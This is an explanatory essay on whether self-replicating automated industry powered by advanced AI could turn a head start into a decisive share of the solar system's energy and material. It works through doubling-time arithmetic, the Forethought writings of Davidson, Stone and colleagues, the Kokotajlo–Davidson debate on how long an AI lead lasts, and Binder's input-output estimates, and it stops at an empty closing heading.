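# Whether self-replicating automated industry makes first-mover advantage decisive in settling the solar system

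## What the question asks

Self-replicating industry is a set of machines that can together produce all or nearly all the parts of another such set from raw material and energy. Nobody has built one. On the Moon or among the asteroids, such an industry could grow by repeated doubling, and a few dozen doublings would take it from a single shipload of equipment to something larger than Earth's entire economy. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence conclude that whoever starts first might control most of the Sun's energy and most of the solar system's material before anyone else could contest it, and might do so without attacking anybody.

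The simplest version of the question has two actors using the same factory design. Suppose the leader lands 100 tonnes of equipment that can build a copy of itself in a year, and the laggard lands an identical 100 tonnes seven years later. By then the leader has 128 factories. If both sides keep doubling every year, the leader will always have 128 factories for each of the laggard's, or just over 99% of the total. That constant ratio is enough for a lasting lead because sunlight and rock are finite, and each side keeps the share it has when no more remain to take.

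The claim that seven years could produce such a lopsided result depends on doubling times far shorter than any national economy has managed. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. At that pace, a lead of seven doublings would take about two centuries to build, and no rival would stay idle that long.

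### The terms

The leader is the actor that starts first, and the laggard is the one that starts later. Either could be a state, a bloc of states or a company. The head start is the time between their two starts, and the doubling time is the time an industry takes to double in size. The leader's advantage depends on how many doublings fit into the head start. If industry doubles every year, a ten-year head start makes the leader's industry about a thousand times as large as the laggard's. If industry doubles every thirty years, the same head start makes it only about 26% larger.

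The seed is the first equipment an actor delivers to a site, and it builds everything else there. A heavier seed costs more to launch but starts further along. Doubling its mass saves one doubling time if the extra mass is as productive as the rest, so an actor can gain time by spending more on launch, up to a point.

Closure is the share of its own parts that an industry can make without imports. An industry that has a mass of a million tonnes, doubles every year and makes 90% of its own parts by mass must import 100,000 tonnes in the first year, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third. Because imports double as fast as the industry, the supply of rockets eventually limits growth, and the doubling time of the machines on the ground no longer matters much. At 99% closure, imports are a tenth as large, which only delays this limit by a little over three doublings.

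Closure by kind of part can also differ sharply from closure by mass. Computer chips weigh very little but are very hard to make, so an industry on the Moon could produce its own metal, glass, motors and solar panels, reach 99% closure by mass, and still depend on Earth for every processor. An embargo on processors would stop this industry, even though launching them from Earth would add little to its costs.

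Advanced AI matters to the argument because it could remove industry's dependence on human labour. Machines already make most of the parts of other machines, but people design, run and repair the plants, and it takes two decades to raise and train a second workforce, compared with a few years to build a second factory. Davidson considers what happens after artificial general intelligence, by which he means the automation of both cognitive work and physical labour. An economy could then use its output to make more computers and robots, whose labour would produce more output. He notes that most economists do not expect this to accelerate growth significantly, so the premise is disputed even for industry on Earth. Dependence on people is a greater handicap away from Earth, since a human crew needs air, food, shielding and usually a way home. An industry that needed a thousand technicians per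 factory would not double every year on the Moon, however capable its machines were.

### What there is to take

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. The Earth catches very little of it. Seen from the Sun, the planet is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,370 kilometres at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres, so the fraction that it intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

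or just under half a billionth. The Sun's whole output is therefore about 2.2 billion times what falls on the Earth. Writers on the subject usually round this to a billion. The difference is a factor of two, which for an industry that grows by doubling means one doubling time.

Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. Thirteen more doublings would match all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and waste heat would make the planet unlivable well before then. The Sun's full output is another 31 doublings beyond the sunlight that strikes the Earth. This is the main reason to expect industry to move outward if it keeps growing at all. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, argue that space industry must eventually outgrow industry on Earth, partly because of the heat limit. They add that there is an incentive to move much sooner, because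 a square metre of collector in certain Earth orbits yields about five to seven times as much usable solar energy as one on the ground.

Collecting sunlight takes material, and the three sources below are discussed most often. Their masses are standard astronomical values, rounded. The last column shows how many times a 100-tonne seed must double to become an industry as heavy as the whole body.

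| Source | Mass (kg) | Compared with the Moon | Doublings from a 100-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt, all bodies together | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 3% | 54 |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 100% | 59 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 450% | 62 |

Nobody could turn all of that into machinery. Much of it lies deep underground, and an industry may run short of one scarce element long before it runs short of rock. Still, the right-hand column shows that an industry able to consume the asteroid belt would need only about seven more doublings to consume Mercury, which has well over a hundred times the belt's mass. The length of the race therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time and on whether doubling can continue, and little on the amount of material.

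An industry that keeps doubling also uses most of its raw material in the last few doublings. After 40 of its 54 doublings, an industry that mined the asteroid belt would have used about one part in 22,000 of it, and a rival that arrived then would still find all the rock it wanted. For a long while, then, the leader could have an enormously larger industry without having much hold on the solar system's resources.

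A few small places are an exception, since they could fill up early. Stone and colleagues list orbits, radio spectrum and lunar sites as scarce assets with no good substitute. The attractive orbits include sun-synchronous ones, whose planes turn through the year in step with the Earth's path around the Sun, so a satellite in the right one can stay in nearly constant sunlight. On the Moon, some high ground near the poles is lit for most of the year and lies close to permanently dark craters that hold ice. An actor could occupy a ridge or an orbital band without self-replicating factories by arriving first with sufficient hardware, and a lead of a few years might be enough. These places are most valuable at the start, when power and water are scarce, and presumably become less valuable as industry spreads.

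### What "decisive" could mean

A "decisive" head start may mean quite different outcomes. The weakest is a larger share of the solar system. If a country with 60% of the world's output also took 60% of the solar system, it would have more than everyone else put together, but the others could combine against it, and the division would match the existing balance of power on Earth. Davidson treats it as an open question whether space has a winner-takes-all dynamic, so that a country with 60% of output could end up with more than 90% of the resources. Without that dynamic, expansion into space could still make a temporary lead permanent, but it would not create the lead.

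A more demanding meaning is a share above 99%. Davidson uses that figure for a country that has outgrown the rest of the world, but it is a convention, and elsewhere in the same essay he uses more than 90% and more than 99.9%. The choice has a limited effect on the head start required. With equal seeds and equal doubling times, a leader needs a head start of a little over three doublings for 90%, between six and seven for 99%, and ten for 99.9%.

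If the leader held 99% of the Sun's output, the remaining 1% would still be about 22 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Rivals could be richer than any society in history and still face an opponent with 99 times their energy. The threshold therefore concerns what rivals could contest and has little to do with how well they would live.

The strongest meaning of "decisive" is the power to exclude others for good. The usual term for this is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 definition, which Davidson quotes, an actor has this when it attains "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns ability, so a leader could have the advantage and never use it. Stone and colleagues define it as complete domination over everyone else without effective opposition, and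 call this a very high bar. Below it they place a "serious" case, in which the leader's industry compounds into a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close. Below that is a baseline in which space matters strategically but the powers that dominate on Earth also dominate in space.

A 99% share of the industry does not guarantee the power to exclude rivals, and an actor could have that power without a large share. A laggard with 1% of the industry and a working nuclear arsenal might still be able to deter others from excluding it. An actor with a modest industry and the means to shoot down every rocket that leaves the Earth could exclude everyone while it owned almost nothing. The sense of "decisive" that fits the original claim combines share and exclusion, and means a share so large that no rival or coalition could later contest it. Over 99% is a workable threshold for this,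 but it is only a proxy and does not prove that rivals would be unable to contest the share.

### Who has asked

The literature that addresses this question directly is small and recent. In August 2025, Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others economically without aggression, and treated seizing unclaimed resources in space as one of two ways it might do so. The same month, the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), raised the possibility that unowned resources in the solar system would let one country or company turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority. In October 2026, Jordan Stone, with Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, asked whether a first mover could keep others out of space altogether or at least make their entry more expensive. Parrack and Davidson then discussed,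 among other topics, whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China pulled ahead on Earth, in the podcast episode Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026).

All four came out of Forethought, and the same few people recur in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be. Davidson calls his essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly. Much of the evidence that could settle the question comes from economists, engineers, lawyers and historians who were not thinking about it.

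### Five conditions

The two-factory example comes out at 99% only if five conditions hold, and any of them could fail.

- The lead must contain enough doublings. Between equals, 99% takes nearly seven. Whether that means seven months or seventy years depends on how fast automated industry can really grow, and on whether the pace is the same for large and small industries.

- No imitator may grow faster. A laggard can copy methods that the leader had to discover, and may improve on them. If the leader doubles every twelve months and the laggard every six, a seven-year lead is gone seven years after the laggard starts.

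- No late entrant may start much larger. In the example, a laggard who landed 12,800 tonnes in place of 100 would draw level on arrival. This remedy gets more expensive with every doubling: twenty years into the leader's growth, the matching seed would weigh about 100 million tonnes.

- The early seed must survive. For its first several doublings the leader's industry is a small cluster of machines in a known place, and an accident, a design fault or a deliberate attack could end it. A rival who understands the arithmetic has the strongest reason to interfere at exactly that stage, when interference is also cheapest.

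- Others must respect the leader's claims or be unable to break them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, so a leader could not simply plant a flag and rely on the law. It would need some mixture of possession, agreement and force. Enough force could also make up for a short lead, since a leader that could keep its rivals' rockets on the ground would not need to be seven doublings ahead when it began.

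## What growth models say about a head start

Suppose the leader lands a seed of mass *S* and the laggard lands an identical seed *L* years later. Both industries double every *T* years. At any date *t* after both have landed, counting from the leader's landing, the leader has S × 2^(t/T) tonnes of industry and the laggard has S × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing the leader's tonnage by the laggard's removes both the seed and the date:

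leader / laggard = 2^(L/T)

If both draw on a single pool of rock or sunlight until it runs out, the leader's final share is

2^(L/T) / (1 + 2^(L/T))

The leader's share depends only on the ratio of the head start to the doubling time. The table gives this share for several combinations of the two, and the last column gives the head start that produces a 99% share. At that share, the leader is 99 times as large as the laggard, which takes a head start of about 6.6 doubling times.

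| Doubling time | 1-year head start | 5-year head start | 10-year head start | Head start needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 50.6% | 52.9% | 55.7% | 199 years |
| 5 years | 53.5% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 33 years |
| 1 year | 66.7% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 94.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 20 months |
| 1 month | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 6.6 months |

A one-year head start gives very little advantage if industry doubles every five years, but an almost decisive one if it doubles every month. The argument therefore depends mostly on estimates of the doubling time, *T*, which have to come from industrial statistics.

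The formula also assumes that doubling continues until the pool is empty. If some bottleneck, such as a fixed supply of imported processors, eventually limits each side to the same number of new tonnes per year, the result changes. Once both sides reach that ceiling, the leader stays ahead by only *L* years of steady output, and the ratio between the two sides falls towards one. With a doubling time of one year, a seven-year head start gives the leader 99% under uninterrupted doubling, but only about 53% seventy years after the leader hits the ceiling.

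### How a laggard can cancel the lead

A laggard can make up for lost time by sending a heavier seed. To match the leader's industry on arrival, it must send 2^(L/T) times as much as the leader first sent, where L is the head start and T is the doubling time. A laggard that only wants to be too large to ignore can send much less. If the leader has a seven-year head start and industry doubles every year, a seed identical to the leader's gives the laggard 0.8% of the pool. A seed 14 times as heavy gives it about 10%, with roughly a ninth of the mass needed for parity.

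A faster design does more than a heavier seed, because its effect grows with time. If the laggard's industry doubles every *T′* years, where *T′* is shorter than *T*, the two are equal when they have completed the same number of doublings:

t/T = (t − L)/T′, which gives t = LT/(T − T′)

If a leader doubles every year and has a two-year head start, a laggard that doubles every 0.8 years catches up 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 years after the leader's start. By then both have doubled ten times, the leader in ten years and the laggard in eight.

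The laggard also has to catch up before the pool runs out, but for large bodies there is plenty of time. A 100-tonne seed needs about 54 doublings to match the mass of the asteroid belt. The laggard draws level in time if its doubling time is shorter than the leader's by more than about *L*/*N*, where *L* is the head start and *N* is the number of doublings needed to use up the pool. For the belt and a seven-year head start, that difference is 7/54, or 0.13 years. If the leader doubles every year, a doubling time 13% shorter would cancel a lead that would otherwise give the leader 99% of the belt. A laggard that doubled every 0.8 years would overtake in year 35 and hold about 94% of the belt when it ran out, around year 50.

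For the orbits and polar ridges that could fill up early, *N* is small, so the start date matters more than the growth rate, the reverse of what holds for large pools. A pool that takes ten doublings to fill will be gone in ten years at a one-year doubling time. A laggard two years behind would need the full 20% edge to share it equally.

An advantage in design is hard to keep, however. The leader can copy a better factory as easily as the laggard can, perhaps more easily, since it has more machines to build it with. If the laggard's industry doubles every 0.8 years and the leader's every year, the laggard gains a quarter of a doubling each year, so it would have to keep its design to itself for 28 years to make up a seven-doubling deficit. If new designs spread within a year or two, neither side's design advantage lasts, and the original head start remains.

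### Growth that speeds up with size

In the exponential model, the ratio between the leader's economy and a follower's stays constant. Davidson's main argument that one country could outgrow the rest relies on superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shortens as the economy gets larger.

Davidson made the historical case for this pattern in an earlier report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021). World output has grown much faster in recent centuries than it did for most of the past 10,000 years, although output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. He attributes the earlier acceleration to labour, capital and technology all increasing with output. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. Then richer families began to have fewer children,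 so extra output stopped producing extra workers. AI and robots that could do all human work would restore that link.

In his Forethought essay, Davidson gives every country the same curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size increases growth. The curve solves the equation dY/dt = kY², so the percentage growth rate is kY, which doubles when output doubles. At t = 1/(kY₀) the denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the equation must fail before this "blow-up time". It can still describe growth on the way to that time, which comes sooner for an economy that starts larger.

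In a hypothetical world with an output of 100, two economies produce 60 and 40, and they neither trade with nor copy each other. If the larger one starts out growing at 3% a year, its blow-up time is 33 years away.

| Share of blow-up time elapsed | Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 23 years |
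| 50% | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 12 years |
| 90% | 30.0 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 2.3 years |
| 99% | 33.0 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 2.8 months |
| 99.5% | 33.2 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% | 6 weeks |

The smaller economy does well by ordinary standards, with its output nearly tripling and its growth rate rising from 2% to 6%. The split between the two economies barely changes for half of the period, and a government that watched only its own statistics would see little cause for alarm until the last few years.

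How much growth the leader needs depends on how large its lead is at the start. Under this equation, 1/Y falls at the same constant rate *k* in both economies, so the gap between their two values of 1/Y never changes. If the larger economy starts at *A* and the smaller at *B*, and the larger has since grown by a factor of *G*, it follows that

larger / smaller = 1 + G × (A/B − 1)

Setting the ratio to 99 gives the growth that each starting split requires.

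| Starting split | Growth needed for a 99% share | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5 to 49.5 | 4,850 times | 12.2 |
| 60 to 40 | 196 times | 7.6 |
| 67 to 33 | 98 times | 6.6 |
| 73 to 27 | 59 times | 5.9 |

A bare majority is a weak starting point. If energy use rose in step with output, twelve doublings of the larger economy would bring the world's energy use to more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and waste heat would become intolerable long before then. Starting from a 60/40 split, the larger economy would need fewer than eight doublings, which would bring energy use to about 1.4% of that sunlight. This would disturb the climate badly but is physically possible.

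Davidson also makes the argument with much slower growth. At 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead on the same growth path. If both later reach a doubling time of two years and stay there, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, and the leader has over 99% of their combined output. This is the exponential formula again, with *L* fixed at 14 years and *T* falling from more than two decades to two years. The two-year pace has to last, though, because the gap reaches 128 to 1 only when the laggard also reaches that pace, 14 years after the leader. During those years, the rival can copy the leader, ally with others or interfere.

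Growth models in which size shortens the doubling time may not apply to a factory on the Moon. Two identical factories take as long to double in number as one does. A larger industry doubles faster only if its size brings more research, specialisation or practice. A small outpost can receive better designs by radio from a large economy on Earth, so the relevant size for an industry in space is probably that of the whole economy supporting it.

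### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is trade. The equation assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output, but countries that trade freely behave more like one economy, so the larger trading bloc pulls away. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone else traded with each other but not with the United States, the equation implies that the US share would fall below 5% by the time the rest of the world was 90% of the way to the point where its output becomes infinite.

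The argument holds only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output. Such a bloc can refuse to trade and still win, which gives it a strong bargaining position. A country below half can't usefully threaten to refuse, because doing so would shrink its share. Davidson doubts that it could pass 50% through trade either, since the natural bargain leaves everybody's share unchanged.

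He suggests two ways past the threshold. In the first, AI multiplies one country's output by eight relative to the rest of the world, as he reckons happened to Britain's share of world output between 1500 and 1900. The United States would then produce about 73% of the total, or China two-thirds if it made the gain instead. In the second, the United States acts with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, a bloc that produces 50.5% of world output on his rounded figures. He counts this as already enough, but by the formula above it is the weakest case in the table, and losing Australia alone would put the bloc below half.

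A country with most of the world's output still cannot make everything it needs. Davidson's example is the semiconductor industry, whose essential steps are spread over many countries. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print circuits onto chips. He supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output by a factor of three. The leader would keep its majority of world output and start growing again, and if its output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. He thinks it more plausible that the leader would loosen its ties with other countries gradually, so that its output never fell.

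The reply assumes that the break would reduce everyone's output by the same proportion. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output and the others lost only half of theirs, a 60/40 split in its favor would become 50/50. The outcome depends on who controls the parts that are hardest to replace. A leader that relies on a few foreign suppliers is in much the same position as a lunar factory that makes everything except its processors.

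### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection, and he says he is most uncertain about this part of the essay. Imitation is faster than discovery. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing methods. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on techniques from American firms. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose as the model used more computation, made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

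Copying limits the head start, *L*. If a rival can learn the leader's methods and build its own seed within *D* years, *L* cannot exceed *D*, however early the leader began. To reach a 99% share, the leader would have to keep its methods secret for 6.6 doubling times. That is less than seven months if the doubling time is one month, but 6.6 years if it is one year, which is longer than most industrial secrets could be expected to last.

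A government could try to make *D* longer, but it would have to work against its own companies. When an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one, both firms gain, and everyone in Germany who studies the machine learns from it. The seller has no reason to care about what they learn. A government trying to outgrow the world would have to ban such sales or charge foreigners for the knowledge they gain, and its own citizens would be poorer in the meantime. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and adds that shutting fellow democracies out of trade would offend many Americans. He can imagine such a policy if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government, or if an alliance of democracies extended today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

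He also gives a reason to expect the new factories to be spread around the world. If American companies had the best AI, it would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI systems would therefore direct, for example, German workers in existing German factories, and the first self-replicating robots might be built in Germany. Each generation of robots would build the next one nearby. If several AI companies competed for this business, German firms could keep most of the profit. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices, but the factories would still be in Germany.

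This seems right about how industry would spread on Earth in peacetime. It applies poorly to the Moon, which has no existing factories or workers to combine with foreign AI, and where a company can build a factory beyond the reach of other governments. The spread of knowledge would still limit the leader in space, but the argument from the location of existing capital would be much weaker.

### The precedent, and the case of a single company

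The last objection Davidson considers is that the winning coalition could itself split. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson answers that people sometimes accept such risks, as plotters do when they stage a coup, and that AI might let the members make binding promises to each other. The replies he finds most convincing are that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a country's government can stop part of it from breaking away. The reply about ideology is doubtful over a long period, since alliances built on ideology have often split. The reply about government is sound but applies only to a single country, and no country today has half of world output.

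Davidson also asks whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world by itself, since a company has relatively few internal divisions. He supposes that a firm with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, assuming it is four times annual output. If the firm's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion before the rival caught up. If it doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, the firm would need nearly nine years to pass $400 trillion, longer than any plausible monopoly would last.

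He initially said he would bet against doubling so fast at that stage. He later added that the relevant moment comes after a "software intelligence explosion", a burst of progress as AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips. That makes monthly doubling more plausible to him, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed. It would need a monopoly, exceptionally fast machines and a government willing to leave it alone while it built an industrial base with obvious military uses.

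### Taking new resources

All of this concerns competition between existing economies. Davidson also argues that a country could overtake the rest by seizing resources nobody owns, above all the sunlight that misses the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would take 60% of the solar system or more than 90%.

The exponential model suggests that if countries launch at the same time, send seeds in proportion to their output and use equally good designs, a 60/40 split in output on Earth becomes a 60/40 split in space. Being 50% larger is equivalent to a head start of only 0.6 doublings. To reach 90%, the larger country would also need an actual head start of 2.6 doublings, and to reach 99% it would need six. Economic size alone therefore makes little difference to the race, and a winner-takes-all result would require an earlier start, a faster design that rivals cannot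 copy, or some way of keeping them out. Davidson notes that rivals who saw the danger might refuse to let the leader take everything, and that the leader might try to reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty.

A strictly proportional division could still matter a great deal. Suppose AI has given one country 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology presumably has limits, and as the leader approaches them, its progress slows while the others keep copying. Eventually every country gets the same output from a given amount of energy and material, so each country's share of output equals its share of resources. If the leader has a quarter of the Earth's resources, it falls back to a quarter of the output. If it had taken 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, it would keep 90% of the output even after its rivals caught up.

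For a head start to be decisive, the leader must finish claiming resources before its technological lead fades. Even after 40 of the 54 doublings needed to use up the asteroid belt, nearly all of the belt's rock would still be open to rivals who had caught up in technology. The leader would still have the larger industry, as in the exponential model, but its share would not be secure unless it held some claim to rock it had not yet touched.

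### Whether Earth decides first

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan Stone made the case for a contest in space, focusing on a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. He argued that a short lead in starting a swarm could become a very large lead in energy, because each collector can power the production of more. In two replies, commenters questioned whether the contest would be decided in space.

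Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, agreed that a one-year lead would be decisive but concluded that nobody would get one. Machines that can build a self-replicating industry in space can presumably build one on Earth, so everybody who had them would start expanding immediately. Waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. In his view, the growth that matters is in a country's total economic strength, and the collectors are only one part of that.

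Stone answered that rivals could fall behind without being idle, if they were spending on something else. A weaker country on Earth might put its effort into space while the leading powers fought for survival or concentrated on their economies at home. It might already own mines and factories in space, accept a cost that others thought absurd, or build slowly and in secret. These are all possible, but each requires the stronger powers to misjudge the situation for several doubling times. With a doubling time of five years, that is easy to imagine, since governments often neglect distant threats for a decade. With a doubling time of one month, a mistake lasting half a year would be enough, although everyone would also have strong reasons to pay attention.

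Davidson asked whether space added anything to his own argument. He could not tell whether Stone had found a feature peculiar to the solar system or had only described superexponential growth in a new place. He guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that one country would gain a decisive advantage before anyone needed to leave.

Stone accepted that the two arguments were similar. He suggested that a leader in space might be able to close off access and, less confidently, that it might reach resources first and defend them. He also thought that starting early in space could eventually be an advantage, because growth on Earth must slow at some point. His subjective estimate was that Earth would determine about 70% of the long-term outcome and the solar system about 30%.

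A country that began with 60% of output would need fewer than eight doublings to reach a 99% share, and could perhaps complete them before heat became a hard limit. A country that began with 50.5% could not, unless it learned to produce much more from each unit of energy. The more evenly matched the powers are when growth takes off, the more likely the contest is to remain unsettled on Earth and move to space. Technological diffusion makes this more likely by keeping the powers evenly matched. Stone's question therefore matters most if Davidson's strongest objection holds.

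### How long an AI lead lasts

If Kokotajlo is right that nobody would wait a year, someone could still get a head start, but probably only by getting the technology first. The question then is how long a lead in AI lasts compared with the time industry takes to double. Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about this in the comments under the Forethought essay on the forum LessWrong.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that gradual progress in AI does not necessarily keep rivals level. Kokotajlo later applied its point about leaks and spies to the diffusion of technology, arguing that spies, defectors and engineers who take apart a rival's products work at human speed. If China's economy and technology were advancing at 100 times the normal rate, American engineers would still need about as long as before to understand a Chinese machine, and it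 would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also get harder, because no human would know the important secrets.

Davidson replied that copying should speed up too. Machines and products would reach other countries faster, and a copier with advanced AI would have the same help as the inventor, plus a finished example to study. He thought spying accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling products and publishing results mattered more.

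Kokotajlo and Davidson had different rivals in mind. Kokotajlo imagined a country with superintelligent AI facing one with none. Davidson assumed that the United States led, that China was six months behind, and that companies in Europe could use AI from both. Kokotajlo conceded that copying could be nearly 100 times faster if both sides had equally capable AI, but thought a six-month gap was too large for that to apply. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, the leading project is progressing at 100 times the human rate while one six months behind has yet to match the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that six months at such a pace might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI.

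They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected the burst of software progress to end and other countries to soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the build-up of factories and robots still had years to go, those countries would have time to recover. Kokotajlo agreed with that reasoning but expected the software burst and the industrial build-up to overlap. He thought that by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader would already have more than half of the capital that matters for further growth and could cut everyone else off. He believed this might be possible even for a country as small as Israel, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

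In these formulas, the leader's share of output depends heavily on the doubling time. With a six-month head start over rivals of equal combined size, the leader gets 59% if industry doubles every year, 80% if it doubles every three months and 98.5% if it doubles every month. A real leader would start smaller than its rivals combined. A country with a quarter of world output must triple in size relative to the rest to reach half, which takes 1.6 doublings even if the others don't grow. To get there in six months, the country would need its industry to double in less than four months. At Davidson's estimated doubling time of about one year, it would need an AI lead of 19 months.

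## What industrial statistics say about the speed of automated industry

Davidson estimates that today's factories would take about one year to reproduce themselves if they never ran short of workers. Governments already collect most of the figures needed to calculate this. An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

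The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest possible growth from figures of this kind.

### A two-industry example

In a hypothetical economy, robots do all the work and make only steel and machines. Each machine used in steelmaking produces 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine used in machine-building produces two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each. New machines start work the following January, and nothing wears out.

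The economy begins with 100 machines. If 50 make steel and 50 build machines, the steelmakers produce 500 tonnes in a year, exactly what the builders need for 100 new machines, so the number of machines doubles. Any other split is slower. If 80 make steel and 20 build, the builders finish only 40 new machines and most of the steel goes unused. If the split is reversed, there is only enough steel for 40.

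Von Neumann's growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it reinvests all its output and keeps its industries in the best proportions for growth. With hundreds of industries, the bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of annual outputs, Ax is what production uses up, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. B is the stock of equipment behind each unit of annual output, so gBx is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate g. Von Neumann's rate is the only value of g that allows every output to be positive. In the example, the steel equation is 500 = 5 × 100 and the machine equation is 100 = g × (500/10 + 100/2), so g = 1, or 100% a year.

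Small changes to the example slow its growth. If half the machines make consumer goods, only 50 new machines are added in the first year, and doubling takes between 20 and 21 months. If each machine instead needs an extra year for installation, the number at work in successive years is 100, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 800. Growth settles at about 62% a year, which gives a doubling time of 17 months.

The most drastic change is to require a human operator for each machine in a country of 100 people. The second hundred machines then stand idle, and nobody has a reason to build a third hundred. Real economies are close to this position. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing what has worn out.

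### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applied the method to the United States in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries. He assumed that AI could do all human work and that no other technology improved, and found that physical output could double roughly every year.

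Binder sets out the calculation in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses 398 of the industries. He first treats labour as free and then includes its cost. He prices a robot body at $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The robots' computing is done in data centres. He estimates that one server, costing $425,000 with its share of the building and power supply, could replace more than a hundred workers.

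He then adds higher mining and fuel costs, average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and a standard economic model of how much people would choose to consume. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Today's working hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
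|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel at twice the capital cost | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. He summarises the results as a doubling time of about a year, well under two years with construction delays, and about 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output.

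With plants running day and night, even a two-year wait for every new building would lengthen the doubling time only from 11 months to 17. The wait could be much shorter, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

In Binder's own series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 at today's working hours, and from 11 to 18 if plants run day and night. His essay nevertheless says that such an increase would have no significant effect on growth. An error of that size is quite possible for chips, because the estimate he uses for the computing power that matches a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

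Giving up fossil fuels also slows growth. Growing the economy to four times its present size would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels and batteries, or with nuclear plants, Binder estimates a doubling time closer to two years than one. This figure is more relevant to industry in space, which would have no coal or oil and no air to burn them in.

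These doubling times are probably all too long because they assume 2017 methods. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so it now needs more equipment for each unit of output. The same calculation gives a maximum growth rate more than twice as high for 1947 as for 2017. Binder also considers an economy that has no offices or payroll departments, builds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and returns to older methods where they are faster. These adjustments lower his central estimate to between four and eight months, though he considers several of them much less certain than the basic result.

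### The first few years

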